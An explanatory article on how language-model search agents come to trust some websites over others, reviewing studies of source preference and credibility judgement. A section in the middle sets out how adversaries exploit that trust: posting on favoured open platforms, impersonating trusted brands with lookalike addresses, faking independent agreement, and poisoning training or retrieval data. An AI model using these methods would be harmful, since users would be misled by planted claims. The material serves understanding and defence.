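# How language model agents learn which websites to trust, and how that trust is exploited

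## How an agent comes to rely on one website rather than another

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. On its own, it can answer a question only from what it learned in training. A language model agent is a large language model with tools, such as web search or a page reader, which it calls repeatedly until it can finish its task. To answer a question about the world, an agent searches the web, reads part of the results and writes one answer with citations. Public services that do this, such as ChatGPT Search, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode, are called AI search.

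A conventional search engine shows a ranked list of links and leaves the reader to compare them. An AI search system chooses among the pages before the reader sees any of them, as *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) points out. The choice has also become harder. According to *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025), older systems that fed documents to a language model mostly drew on small, vetted collections, whereas an agent on the open web has to weigh encyclopedias against jokes, rumours and propaganda.

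A source is the site, outlet or account that a piece of information comes from, usually identified by its web domain. Agents select or believe information from some sources more readily than from others, even when the content is equally good. This tendency, called source preference, amounts to a ranking of the web by trust, although usually nobody has given the agent such a ranking.

### From a question to a cited answer

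Suppose a parent asks whether regulators have approved a new asthma drug for young children. The agent must first decide whether to search the web. According to *Web search tool*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, the company's model Claude searches when a request depends on recent or changing information and answers directly when it concerns established facts. If the agent doesn't search, it consults no websites and answers from what the model learned in training.

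If the agent does search, it writes a query, which is seldom the user's exact question. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target a molecule named CCR8. ChatGPT might send a search partner the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", look at the results, and then search for news of one particular drug at that year's conferences. Google describes a "query fan-out", in which its AI features issue several related searches for one question. The wording of a query affects which sites appear, so one with the asthma drug's chemical name will tend to bring up journals and regulators, while one in a worried parent's words will tend to bring up forums.

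In the next step, called retrieval, the search engine finds matching pages, ranks them, and places them in the model's input. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* explains that its ordinary web ranking is built into AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, so whatever raises a page in the ordinary ranking can help it there too. Results may also be filtered before they reach the model. Liu and colleagues describe a reranker, a second program that scores the candidate pages for relevance and credibility, and newer versions of Anthropic's tool let Claude write code that removes irrelevant results. *Programmatic Search Agents* (2026) points out that an agent reasons only over what the search system returns, not over all the pages the system considered. Even an excellent page can't inform the agent's answer if it is dropped at this stage, unless a later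 search returns it.

Some agents receive the full text of pages along with the search results, while others see a list and must choose what to open. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026), for example, instructs its agent to browse the current ranking and inspect a document that looks promising. An agent choosing this way may have little more to go on than a title, an extract, a position in the list and perhaps a web address, so a familiar name can strongly influence its choice.

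The pages an agent reads may disagree. For example, the regulator's site may list no approval for children under six while a pharmacy's blog reports one. This is a knowledge conflict, a term that covers disagreements between two retrieved texts and between a retrieved text and what the model learned in training. The second kind can arise when the model has learned from years of articles about the drug that predate any approval. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) counts a conflict as substantive if sources contradict each other on a core fact, differ significantly on a key number or take clearly opposing positions. Extra detail on one page does not qualify. An agent can acknowledge a substantive conflict in its answer, or it can blend the sources into one unqualified conclusion, which favors one source without telling the parent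 that they disagreed.

Citations come last, and Anthropic's tool attaches to each one the page's address, its title and up to 150 characters of the cited text. Citations are a poor guide to which pages influenced the answer. Liu and colleagues treat retrieval, citation and use in the answer as separate stages, because an agent may visit a page without citing it, or cite one that barely shaped what it wrote. One agent in *CITECHOICE* (2026), an audit of how agents distribute citations, retrieved a median of 12 documents per question but cited a median of six.

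Small advantages multiply from one stage to the next. If a search engine returns site A twice as often as site B, and the agent opens A's results at twice the rate of B's, the agent will read A four times as often. Someone who sees only the final citations can't tell which stage produced this strong preference for A.

### A ranking that nobody wrote down

Agents can work from an explicit ranking. Anthropic's search tool accepts either a list of allowed domains or a list of excluded ones, and a developer can read the list to see which sites the agent may use.

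An agent usually relies on an implicit ranking of websites. Part of this ranking is in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that together determine what the model writes. No single weight represents how trustworthy Reuters is. The rest comes from the search engine's ranking, which combines many signals in a way its owner discloses only in outline. Neither part can be inspected directly, so the ranking can be observed only through the websites the agent chooses.

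*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) hypothesizes that language models have implicit preferences among sources, and that these predictably influence which information the models choose. To look for such preferences, an investigator can ask a model which of two newspapers is better, which gives its stated ranking. The investigator can also show the model the same story under two newspapers' names, have it pick one, and repeat this over many pairs to get its revealed ranking. The two can differ a good deal, and the revealed ranking is the one that bears on what users read. Ahdritz and Kleiman draw a similar distinction between a model's explicit judgements of sources and the implicit ones it acts on.

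### Credibility, popularity, relevance and authority

A source's credibility is how far its claims deserve belief, though psychologists have mostly used the word for the audience's judgement of the source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) trace the psychological research back to studies in the early 1950s that asked people which of several conflicting reports they found most believable. They also borrow a distinction between presumed credibility, which rests on general assumptions about a kind of source (for example, that government agencies are careful and anonymous accounts are not), and reputed credibility, which rests on what third parties report. Either judgement can be wrong about how much belief a source deserves.

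Relevance is how well a page matches a question. A forum thread with the parent's exact question as its title is highly relevant, but every reply in it may be mistaken. Popularity is how many people visit, follow or know a source, and it doesn't always go with reliability. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, sorted news sites by three levels of popularity and two of reliability. They found 22 sites for each of the six combinations, including popular sites that were unreliable and little-known sites that were reliable.

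Authority is the standing that others grant a source through an official role, credentials or links. Google's public explanation of ranking says that its systems look for signs of expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness among relevant pages, and that links from other prominent websites are generally a good sign that information is trustworthy. Inferring credibility from standing is often fair, but people can manufacture the signs. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's engineers as saying that early versions of their research agent consistently chose content farms (sites that turn out text in bulk to rank well in search) over lower-ranked but more authoritative academic papers and personal blogs.

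The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to judge which of two disagreeing experts is more credible: the arguments each expert gives, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and past track record. He thinks track record may be the best. A link from a prominent site is roughly a third-party appraisal, so it fits the list. Popularity alone does not, and agreement among many voices counts only to the extent that they did not all get their opinion from the same place.

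### How much a report should count

There is a standard for how far a report ought to move a reader's belief, and it comes from Bayes' rule in probability theory. It is simplest in terms of odds. Odds of 1 to 1 mean a probability of 50%, and odds of 9 to 1 mean 90%. The rule is:

*odds of the claim after the report = odds before it × (chance that the source makes this report if the claim is true ÷ chance that it makes this report if the claim is false)*

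The source affects the odds only through the fraction in brackets, the likelihood ratio. Suppose the parent's question has a yes or no answer, and the odds start at 1 to 1. A source that is right 90% of the time reports yes. The probability of that report is 0.9 if the true answer is yes and 0.1 if it is no, so the odds of yes are multiplied by 9. A second source, right 60% of the time, reports no. The probability of that report is 0.4 if the answer is yes and 0.6 if it is no, so the odds are multiplied by two thirds. The final odds are 6 to 1 in favour of yes, a probability of about 86%.

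An agent that treated the two sources as equals would stay at 50%, and one that ignored the weaker source would stop at 90%, which is slightly too confident. The rule also applies to the model's existing beliefs. If training had left it 90% confident that the answer was no, it would start at odds of 1 to 9 for yes, and the same two reports would bring it to 2 to 3, or 40%. The rule doesn't determine how confident the model should have been before the reports, but old training data deserves less weight for facts that change, such as drug approvals. Ashkinaze and colleagues use a looser version of this rule, requiring that a model change its belief more for a more reliable source.

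The example assumes that each source is as likely to call a true claim false as to call a false claim true, and that neither source copied the other. Without the first assumption, a source's share of right answers can be very misleading. If a site describes every drug as approved, and regulators have approved 90% of the drugs it covers, the site is right 90% of the time. But its report is no evidence that a particular drug is approved, because the site would describe the drug that way whether or not it was, which makes the likelihood ratio 1. Goldman shows that a blind follower's agreement also adds no evidence once the leader's report is known, because the follower is just as likely to agree if the claim is false as if it is true.

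An agent also has to estimate for itself how accurate each website is, and the website's reports are part of its evidence. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares models in which each report changes both the reader's belief in the claim and the reader's trust in the source. In the model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a source is either perfectly reliable or reports at random. If a source has an 80% chance of being reliable and would otherwise choose its reports by coin toss, it will be right 90% of the time on average. If it then reports a claim that the reader thought only 10% likely, the reader's belief in the claim rises to 50%, while the chance that the source is reliable falls from 80% to 44%. A rival model by Erik Olsson also includes the possibility that the source lies systematically, in which case its reports would be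 informative if the reader knew to reverse them.

### Where the ranking comes from, and how others can bend it

Nobody gives an agent error rates for millions of websites, so it has to use a substitute, which has three possible origins.

One source of an agent's preferences is pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, much of it from the web. In that text, people often quote some newspapers as authoritative and mock others. Khan and colleagues conjecture that models absorb these collective perceptions of brands along with facts. They suggest that different models may favour similar sources because they train on shared large collections of web text.

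In preference training, which comes later, people or other models judge which of two answers is better, and the developer adjusts the weights to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a separate model to predict these judgements, then trains the language model to produce answers that the separate model rates highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the judged pairs, without a separate model. If the judges tend to prefer answers that cite official bodies, the model can learn to cite them, even if nobody intended to teach it that. A developer can also encourage this with written instructions in the model's input, without changing the weights.

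The last possible origin of this reliance is the search system. It may always rank one site near the top, and even a model with no preference of its own would then come to rely on that site. An investigator can partly separate these origins by swapping the source names on identical texts, which isolates the model's contribution, or by running the same model with two different search engines.

An adversary, meaning anyone who wants agents to repeat a claim regardless of its truth, can exploit each of these points. The easiest way is to publish through a source that agents already favour. Many such sources are open platforms, such as forums, video sites and blog hosts, where anyone with an account can post. Liu and colleagues describe a citation–governance gap, in which an AI search service repeatedly cites a domain, but a different company, often with few checks on new accounts, controls who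 can post there. Much of this activity is ordinary marketing. Both honest and dishonest businesses use generative engine optimization (GEO), the practice of writing or placing web content so that AI search cites or repeats it.

An adversary without access to a trusted site can appear credible by using a web address that resembles a known newspaper's, copying the style of an official notice, or creating a set of pages that seem to agree independently. Khan and colleagues warn of brand impersonation because models that prefer one name tend to prefer names that look like it. The third route is to change what a model learns by planting text where developers will collect it for training. Similarly, an adversary can insert documents into the collection that a system searches, though Liu and colleagues note that this usually takes more access than an ordinary account on a public website provides.

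In terms of the odds rule, all of these attacks lead the agent, in effect, to apply the wrong likelihood ratio to a report. A false post on a respected forum benefits from the forum's good record, and a counterfeit newspaper benefits from the record of the real one. Planted training text can give a source a good reputation that its record doesn't support.

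## Measuring which sources agents favour

Citation counts alone can't measure source preference, because an agent may cite Reuters more often than a small local newspaper just because Reuters publishes more stories or ranks higher in search. To rule out such explanations, an investigator can put different names on the same text or invent sources that no model has read about. Both methods give tight control, but the choice they present is artificial. An investigator can also let agents search the live web and compare only results that meet the request equally well. This is more realistic but gives less control, because two real pages always differ in some way.

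### The same text under different names

Khan and colleagues showed 12 language models two versions of a news story, each labelled with the name of a different outlet. They told each model to act as a news editor and choose the version it would rather publish, judging by journalistic standards. An OpenAI model had written both versions in different words, so neither carried an outlet's house style. They compared every pair of outlets and controlled for the order of the stories. They ran similar tests on 50 academic journals and conferences, using paraphrased abstracts, and on 70 online shops, using identical product descriptions and prices.

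Each source's preference percentage is the share of its comparisons that it wins, so an outlet that wins 45 of 60 scores 75%. If names had no effect on a model's choices, every outlet would score about 50%, and the standard deviation (a measure of spread) would be near zero. If the model always followed a strict ranking of the outlets, scores would run from 0% to 100%, with a standard deviation of about 29 points. For a set of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news outlets, the standard deviation was 18 points for OpenAI's GPT-4.1-Mini and 20 for Microsoft's Phi-4. Both figures are well below the 29 points of a strict ranking, but the name alone often determined which story the models picked.

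Khan and colleagues conclude that larger models have stronger preferences. On the same news outlets, the spread was 21 points for a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with about 7 billion weights and 8 points for one with 1.5 billion. Meta's Llama models show a similar difference. But the smaller Qwen model had the stronger preferences among academic venues (16 points against 8), and the larger of two models from the French company Mistral had the weaker preferences among news outlets. All the tested models whose size is public have fewer than 15 billion weights, so these results are weak evidence about the largest models in use today.

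The investigators used Kendall's tau to compare two models' rankings. It is the share of source pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Models with strong preferences had strongly correlated rankings. The smallest Llama and Qwen models agreed less with the others, as expected given their weak preferences. A user who switches from one assistant to another may therefore keep getting news from much the same outlets.

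The rankings also depend on the subject. Models chose an abstract labelled with the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health and medicine, but only 19% of the time for papers on computer vision. Between two leading conferences, they favoured ACL for computational linguistics and CVPR for computer vision. The electronics retailer Best Buy won 97% of comparisons for electronics and 51% for groceries. This is sensible, since a medical journal's reputation is poor evidence of a vision paper's quality, but it means that no single ranking can describe which sources a model trusts. Some choices are harder to defend, such as ranking *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, above a specialist conference on machine translation for papers on computational linguistics.

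Preferring one of two identical texts because of the outlet's name can be reasonable. A model can't see the interviews and fact-checking behind a story, and an outlet's record is some evidence about them. The relabelling test measures how much the name affects the model's choice, but not how much it should. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) uses a similar design for models that read images of pages, changing the outlet's name while keeping layout and content fixed, but it covers only eight outlets.

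### Real articles with exchanged names

Synthetic stories give a model little to judge by besides the source's name, so the name might matter less among real articles. Khan and colleagues tested this with coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that shows left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on the same event side by side. For each event, a model saw all three articles and chose one.

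The choices changed substantially when the investigators revealed the outlets' names. The investigators then swapped the names, for example by putting a left-leaning outlet's name on the right-leaning article and the reverse. The selection shifted noticeably towards the articles that now carried the favoured names. Because the texts stayed the same, this change had to come from the names. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and would select a right-leaning article if it appeared under one of those outlets' names. Part of the skew therefore came from the names, though someone who saw only the final selection might conclude that the models disliked right-leaning content.

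In another condition, the model was instructed not to be swayed by its preconceptions about particular news sources and to judge only the quality of the article. This did little to reduce the preference, and sometimes increased the share of left-leaning and centrist selections. But the models could follow other instructions about what to weigh. When Khan and colleagues told GPT-4.1-Nano to prioritise price in choosing among Amazon sellers, it picked the cheapest offer 70% of the time, up from 48%. The price instruction probably worked better because the model could look for the price, whereas to ignore a name it would have to know how much the name was affecting its choice.

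### Sources that do not exist

Schuster and colleagues invented their sources because, with real outlets, an investigator can't easily separate a model's preference for *The New York Times* from its preference for newspapers in general. They used four types of source: government offices (such as the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights"), newspapers, private individuals, and social media accounts with names like @GrantedMortal7505.

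They invented the facts as well. They wrote tables describing 373 fictional people, places, companies and other entities, then made copies that each changed a single detail, such as a date of birth, to produce 7,440 conflicting pairs. A model saw both tables and had to answer a multiple-choice question about the disputed detail. It could not have learned the answer in training, because there is none, and the tables did not differ in writing style. They tested 13 open-weight models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, released in 2024 and early 2025.

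Their measure is the change in the model's answer when the sources appear:

*source preference = probability of answer A with sources named − probability of answer A with no sources named*

Suppose a model gives the first table's date of birth a probability of 55% when neither table has a source, perhaps because it tends to pick whatever comes first. The probability rises to 67% when the civil registry is named above the first table and a social media account above the second. Subtracting 55 from 67 removes the effect of the tendency to pick the first table and leaves a preference for the registry of 12 percentage points. Schuster and colleagues averaged this difference over the conflicting pairs, showing each pair in both orders.

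Every model favoured a table with a named source over one marked as having no source. The overall order of preference was government, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media accounts. Agreement among the models was high (Kendall's W was 0.74, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings), and 11 of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The overall order held across several rewordings of the prompt, and in 11 models it also held when the investigators added the option of saying that the question couldn't be answered. That option would usually have been the wise choice, but nine of the models gave it an average probability of less than 13% when the sources were shown.

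Models also tended to favour claims from newspapers with a higher stated circulation and accounts with more followers. To check whether the models were simply favouring larger numbers, the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID, and the preference disappeared. A source's gender, age and academic title had only weak effects.

A similar method can isolate the effect of a source's track record. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) kept the source and its false claim fixed and varied only the stated accuracy of the source on earlier questions. Models followed the false claim more often as the stated accuracy rose. The odds rule requires a change in this direction, although it assumes that the stated record is true. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) instead swapped the high and low reliability labels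 on pieces of evidence without changing the texts or site names, so any change in the verdict must come from the labels.

The controls in Schuster and colleagues' experiment limit how far its results generalise. The models had to answer without reasoning step by step or searching further, and both answers were equally plausible, which is seldom true of a real dispute. All the material was in English, with newspaper and personal names modelled on American ones. The ranking shows which types of source models favour when they have no other information about the source. A particular blog can still outrank a particular ministry, and other factors can change the ranking. Schuster and colleagues found that simply repeating a claim could reverse the order.

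### Stated and revealed rankings

Asking a model which sources it trusts would take much less work. Both groups tried this and compared the answers with the choices the same models had made.

The models' stated preferences were usually stronger than those shown in their choices. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-Mini to rank pairs of news outlets without any articles, its scores had a spread of 29 points, close to a strict order, compared with 18 when it chose between stories. The difference was far larger for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model comparing online shops. It stated clear preferences when asked about the shops, with a spread of 17 points, but the spread was about 1 point when it chose between identical products, so the shop's name had almost no effect on its choice.

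The stated and revealed rankings could also run in opposite directions. GPT-4.1-Mini appeared to favour news sources with fewer followers on X when asked directly, but gave more weight to sources with more followers when choosing articles. The correlation between the two rankings varied widely across models and kinds of source.

To compare stated preferences with behaviour, Schuster and colleagues asked their 13 models about 15 contrasts, such as a government office against a newspaper or an older person against a younger one, using 20 wordings of the question. In 139 of the 195 cases, the stated preference pointed the same way as the model's behaviour and was significantly stronger. In 38 cases, it significantly reversed. Many of the reversals came from models that had behaved differently from the majority. For example, only two models had believed younger people over older people when resolving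 conflicts, and both sided with the majority when asked. As a result, the models agreed more in their stated preferences (0.77) than in their behaviour (0.59).

Asking models which sources they prefer would therefore overstate both how strongly they favour sources and how similar their preferences are. Some gap between stated preferences and actual choices is to be expected, because two texts differ in more ways than two names. But to find out which outlets an agent will rely on, a developer has to test it on tasks close to its real ones, as Khan and colleagues recommend.

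### Matching results from live search

The agents in these experiments didn't search for their own material. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 agents built on models including GPT-5.6-Luna, Gemini-3.7-Flash and DeepSeek-v4-Flash. The agents were given 4,822 requests for products, places to stay or research papers. An agent wrote a query, received up to ten live results, and selected as many as it thought worth showing the user. It saw each result's title, web address and a short extract, but couldn't open the page.

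Here the results differ in quality, so the researchers had to find pairs of equal quality. They broke each request into checkable requirements, such as a sea view or a price under $50. A separate language model judged which requirements each result met from its title and extract, with the site's name removed. It agreed with human judges on 85% to 89% of requirements, about as often as the humans agreed with each other. Two results from different sites form a matched pair if they meet the same requirements, not just the same number of them.

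Position in the list also affects selection. To cancel out this effect, Song and colleagues showed the agent each list as many times as it had results, moving every result down one place each time and the last one to the top. A list of nine results gives nine versions, and every result appears once in each position. They could then compare an Amazon result in third place with a matched Walmart result in third place. If the agent selected only one of the two, that site won, and if it selected both or neither, the sites tied.

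A simple win rate would still mislead, because sites face different opponents. A shop that mostly appears alongside unpopular sites would look better than it is. The Bradley–Terry model solves this problem, as rating systems do for chess players who haven't all played each other. It gives each site a rating, β, and finds the set of ratings that best accounts for all the comparisons at once. An extension by the statistician Roger Davidson adds a parameter, ν, for how common ties are. For sites A and B, the probabilities of the three outcomes are in these proportions:

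*A wins : B wins : tie = e^β(A) : e^β(B) : ν × e^((β(A) + β(B)) ÷ 2)*

The average site has a rating of 0. A site's preference score is its probability of beating that average site minus its probability of losing to it:

*preference score = (e^β − 1) ÷ (e^β + 1 + ν × e^(β ÷ 2))*

If a site has a rating of 0.3 and the tie parameter is 1, its wins, losses and ties against the average site are in the proportions e^0.3 to 1 to e^0.15, or about 1.35 to 1 to 1.16. The site wins 38.4% of the time, loses 28.5% and ties 33.1%. Its score is the win rate minus the loss rate, or about 0.10, so the agent would select its results about 10 percentage points more often than equally good results from the average site.

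All 12 agents favoured some sites and avoided others in every kind of search. The four most frequent sites for each kind of request gave 144 combinations of agent and site, and 110 of them showed a statistically significant preference. The median score was +15 points for favoured sites and −18 for avoided ones. The agents mostly agreed, and only two of these 12 sites were significantly favoured by one agent and significantly avoided by another. The table gives the lowest and highest scores that Song and colleagues measured among the agents for some common sites. arXiv is a repository of research papers and Medium is a blog host.

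| Site | Kind of request | Lowest score (points) | Highest score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart | Products | +11 | +25 |
| Amazon | Products | −6 | +27 |
| Reddit | Products | −37 | −13 |
| Booking.com | Places to stay | +6 | +21 |
| Expedia | Places to stay | −21 | −3 |
| Facebook | Places to stay | −52 | −19 |
| arXiv | Research papers | +16 | +34 |
| Medium | Research papers | −26 | −5 |

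The contrast between Booking.com and Expedia is striking because both are hotel booking sites and the matched results met the same requirements. The low scores for Reddit and Facebook are harder to interpret. A Reddit thread may match a shop's page by mentioning every feature a user wants in a jacket, but the user can't buy the jacket there. Matched results can also differ in ways the requirements don't capture, such as how complete the extract is or how current the page looks. A negative score may therefore reflect a reasonable judgement about the page as well as an attitude to the site.

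Song and colleagues also found that sites whose results met more requirements on average tended to have higher scores, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.78 for each agent's 20 most frequent sites. One explanation is that models learn to use a site's name as a shortcut for judging quality, which the team's training experiments show is possible. Another is that results from better sites have other merits that the matching doesn't account for.

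### When a favoured site beats a better result

Small preferences among equally good results would do users little harm. To find out whether agents also pass over better results, Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one result met every requirement the other met, plus one more. They counted an inversion when the agent selected only the worse result. The inversion rate is the share of inversions among comparisons in which the agent selected exactly one of the two.

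When both results came from neutral sites, the median inversion rate across agents and kinds of request was 19%. When the worse result came from a favoured site and the better one from an avoided site, it was 68%. When the better result came from the favoured site and the worse one from the avoided site, it was 2%. Without any source preference, the rates of 68% and 2% should have been about the same.

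Being on an avoided site can hurt a good page more than being on a favoured site helps a weaker one. In each kind of search, most agents made more inversions when the better result was on an avoided site and the worse one on a neutral site than when the better result was on a neutral site and the worse one on a favoured site.

These rates don't prove that the name caused the choice. Song and colleagues used the same runs to identify the favoured and avoided sites and to count inversions. If agents avoid Facebook pages because the extracts are messy, the mess will both lower Facebook's score and produce inversions against it. The extra requirement may also be minor enough that a sensible person would trade it for something else.

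### What the web address contributes

To isolate the effect of a site's name, Song and colleagues showed 11 of the agents the saved result lists again, with every web address hidden and the site names masked in the text. They then restored the addresses, and finally the names. Restoring both raised the scores of favoured sites by an average of 5.8 points and lowered those of avoided sites by 5.9. For nine of the 11 agents, the address alone accounted for more than 80% of this change.

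The two shifts total less than 12 points, while the median favoured and median avoided scores among the most frequent sites differ by 33 points. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different groups of sites, but it suggests that the visible name explains only part of what the live-search scores measure. The rest could come from real differences between the pages, or from agents recognising a site by its style even when its name is missing.

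The investigators also swapped addresses within matched pairs of results, one from a favoured site and one from an avoided site. They masked the names in the text, showed each text under both addresses and in both positions, and required the agent to choose exactly one result. In all three kinds of search, all 12 agents selected the same text more often under the favoured address. The difference ranged from 19 to 65 percentage points for products, 9 to 21 for research papers and 2.5 to 24 for places to stay, where three of the 12 results were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Llama-4-Maverick showed the largest effect, choosing the product with the favoured address 82% of the time. These effects are larger than those from hiding addresses, partly because an agent forced to choose between two equally good results has little else on which to base its choice.

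This is the study's strongest evidence that the address itself changes what agents select. It applies to agents that see only a title, an extract and an address. An agent that reads whole pages may rely less on the address.

The agents' written reasoning suggests that they may favour a site partly because they infer missing details from its name. One user wanted a *Star Wars* shirt for under $50, and neither result gave a price. The agent chose Walmart's result over eBay's because Walmart's prices were typically low. When Song and colleagues added the same acceptable price to both results in such pairs, all five models they tested chose the favoured site less often. For Tulu-3-8B, the rate fell from 88% to 59%, so assumptions about price may explain much of its preference. For Qwen3.5-27B, it fell only from 96% to 94%.

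## Whether the favoured sources are the reliable ones

An agent's preferences among sources do little harm if the sources it favours are the more reliable ones. Checking this requires a measure of reliability that doesn't come from a model. For news sites, researchers usually use ratings from organisations whose staff assess outlets, such as NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. In *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) merged six sets of ratings into one score for each of 11,520 websites. The score is the weighted combination of the six that captures the most variation between the sites' ratings. The six sets largely agreed, which suggests they measure something in common.

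### What models know about news sites

In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2023) compared these expert scores with language models' ratings. For their 2025 revision, they gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta the web addresses of 7,523 news sites, but no articles. Each model had to rate a site's credibility from 0 to 1, or answer −1 if it didn't know the site. They compared raters using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two raters put the sites in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order reverses the other.

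On the 3,077 sites that every model rated, the average correlation was 0.79 between two models but only 0.50 between a model and the experts. Like Khan and colleagues, Yang and Menczer suspect that the models agree with each other because they share training text.

Larger models more often declined to rate less popular sites, while smaller ones made more mistakes about them. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the site of the American Lyme Disease Foundation, for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund. Among the sites that did get a rating, however, the models' agreement with the experts had no clear link to popularity.

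All nine models date from 2024. Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, found that models agreed much more closely with Media Bias/Fact Check, at 0.80 to 0.84 for 27 American outlets and 0.86 to 0.93 for 20 German ones. This is poor evidence that models have improved, because the outlets were prominent enough to appear in opinion surveys and the closest match on the American ones came from Mixtral 8x7B, a 2023 model.

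### Changing an answer when an outlet disagrees

A model that can rate outlets when asked may still ignore those ratings when it answers a question. Ashkinaze and colleagues built a benchmark called Learn2Discern to measure how much a source's reliability affects a model's beliefs. It has 4,248 questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. The model first answers from memory. The researchers then tell it that a named news site gives a figure for the answer, and ask it again. The figure is the true answer multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three, so reliable and unreliable sites are equally likely to be wrong.

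The researchers define source discernment as the rank correlation between the size of the model's change of answer and the reliability of the site. A positive value means that the model tends to move further for more reliable sites. Truth discernment is the rank correlation between the size of the change and the improvement that the claim offers:

*improvement = distance from the first answer to the truth − distance from the claim to the truth*

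Suppose the true answer is 40 and the model first says 70, which is off by 30. A claim of 20 is off by only 20, so its improvement is +10. A claim of 80 is off by 40, so its improvement is −10. A model with good truth discernment would move its answer further toward the first claim than toward the second, whichever sites made them.

In nearly 670,000 trials with 13 models and 132 news sites, source discernment ranged from 0.019 to 0.06, barely above zero, the score of a model unaffected by reliability. Truth discernment varied much more, from −0.25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.22 for GPT-5. The table compares older and newer models from two companies. The last column shows how often a model kept a correct first answer when the site's claim was false.

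| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Kept a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.026 | −0.043 | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 0.032 | 0.22 | 92% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.043 | −0.07 | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.043 | 0.09 | 78% |

Newer models were better at resisting bad claims, but not at telling good sites from bad ones. Larger models showed a similar pattern, except that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had slightly higher source discernment than their smaller versions, by less than 0.03, and the larger of two Qwen models had worse truth discernment than the smaller one. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that a model can often work out whether a figure is plausible by reasoning, but can judge a site only if it has learned about that site.

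A site's popularity correlated more strongly than its reliability with how far models moved (0.07 compared with 0.03), but each accounted for less than 1% of the variation. The popularity score depends on links from other sites, so it may reflect standing among website owners more than the number of readers.

A model can't realistically reach a perfect source discernment of 1, because the correlation also depends on how much each question allows an answer to change. An answer about a country's population can change by millions, while one about the number of legs an animal has can't. Ashkinaze and colleagues therefore also compared pairs of trials with the same question and the same multiplier. The more reliable site produced the larger change 51% or 52% of the time, against 50% by chance. Ties count as half, which pulls the result towards 50% for a model that often keeps its original answer,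 but a large hidden effect is still unlikely.

The models started with a wrong answer in about 64% of trials. They then moved towards the truth in 21% of all trials, moved away from it in 22%, and did not change their answer in 20%. Real websites would probably do less damage, because four of the five multipliers used in the trials produce a false claim.

### Misjudging a site and ignoring one's own judgement

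Low source discernment could mean that models misjudge which sites are reliable, or that they judge reliability well enough but don't act on their judgements. To separate the two, Ashkinaze and colleagues used a prompt that told the model to rate the site's reliability first and to change its answer more for reliable sites. The models' ratings correlated at 0.41 with the expert scores, so misjudgement was part of the problem.

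The researchers then tested whether the models followed their own ratings. Under this prompt, the size of a change had a correlation of 0.089 with the expert score and 0.46 with the rating that the model itself had just given. The models therefore followed their own ratings much more closely than the experts', but still far from consistently, even though the prompt instructed them to use the ratings.

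The correlation of 0.46 may also overstate how well the models judge sources. The model saw the claim before it rated the site, so an absurd claim could have lowered both its rating of the site and its willingness to change its answer. That would raise the correlation even if the site's name had no influence. It is often reasonable to trust a source less when it makes an unlikely claim, but that is different from knowing the source's record.

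The model had only the user's word for what the site said, so it might reasonably have discounted all such claims equally, whichever outlet the user named. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested this explanation in 8,000 further trials with GPT-4.1-Mini and GPT-5-Mini. They told the models either that a web search had verified the site's statement or that a search had returned it. Source discernment stayed between 0.002 and 0.037, and none of the differences from the original wording was statistically significant. This makes the explanation unlikely for those two models, although neither had actually searched.

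### Repeating a source that the model distrusts

These results seem to conflict with the experiments in which swapping a source's name changed which text a model chose, perhaps because those models had to choose between two texts, whereas here a single outlet challenged the model's own answer. The SMeL Test, which Ahdritz and Kleiman published in August 2025, includes both situations.

GPT-4o wrote documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of seven kinds of source. These ranged from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and *The New York Times* down to fan fiction and rambling, conspiratorial texts with no author. Each document came with a web address or the label "Unknown", and the prompt included an instruction to judge the sources and discard the less trustworthy ones.

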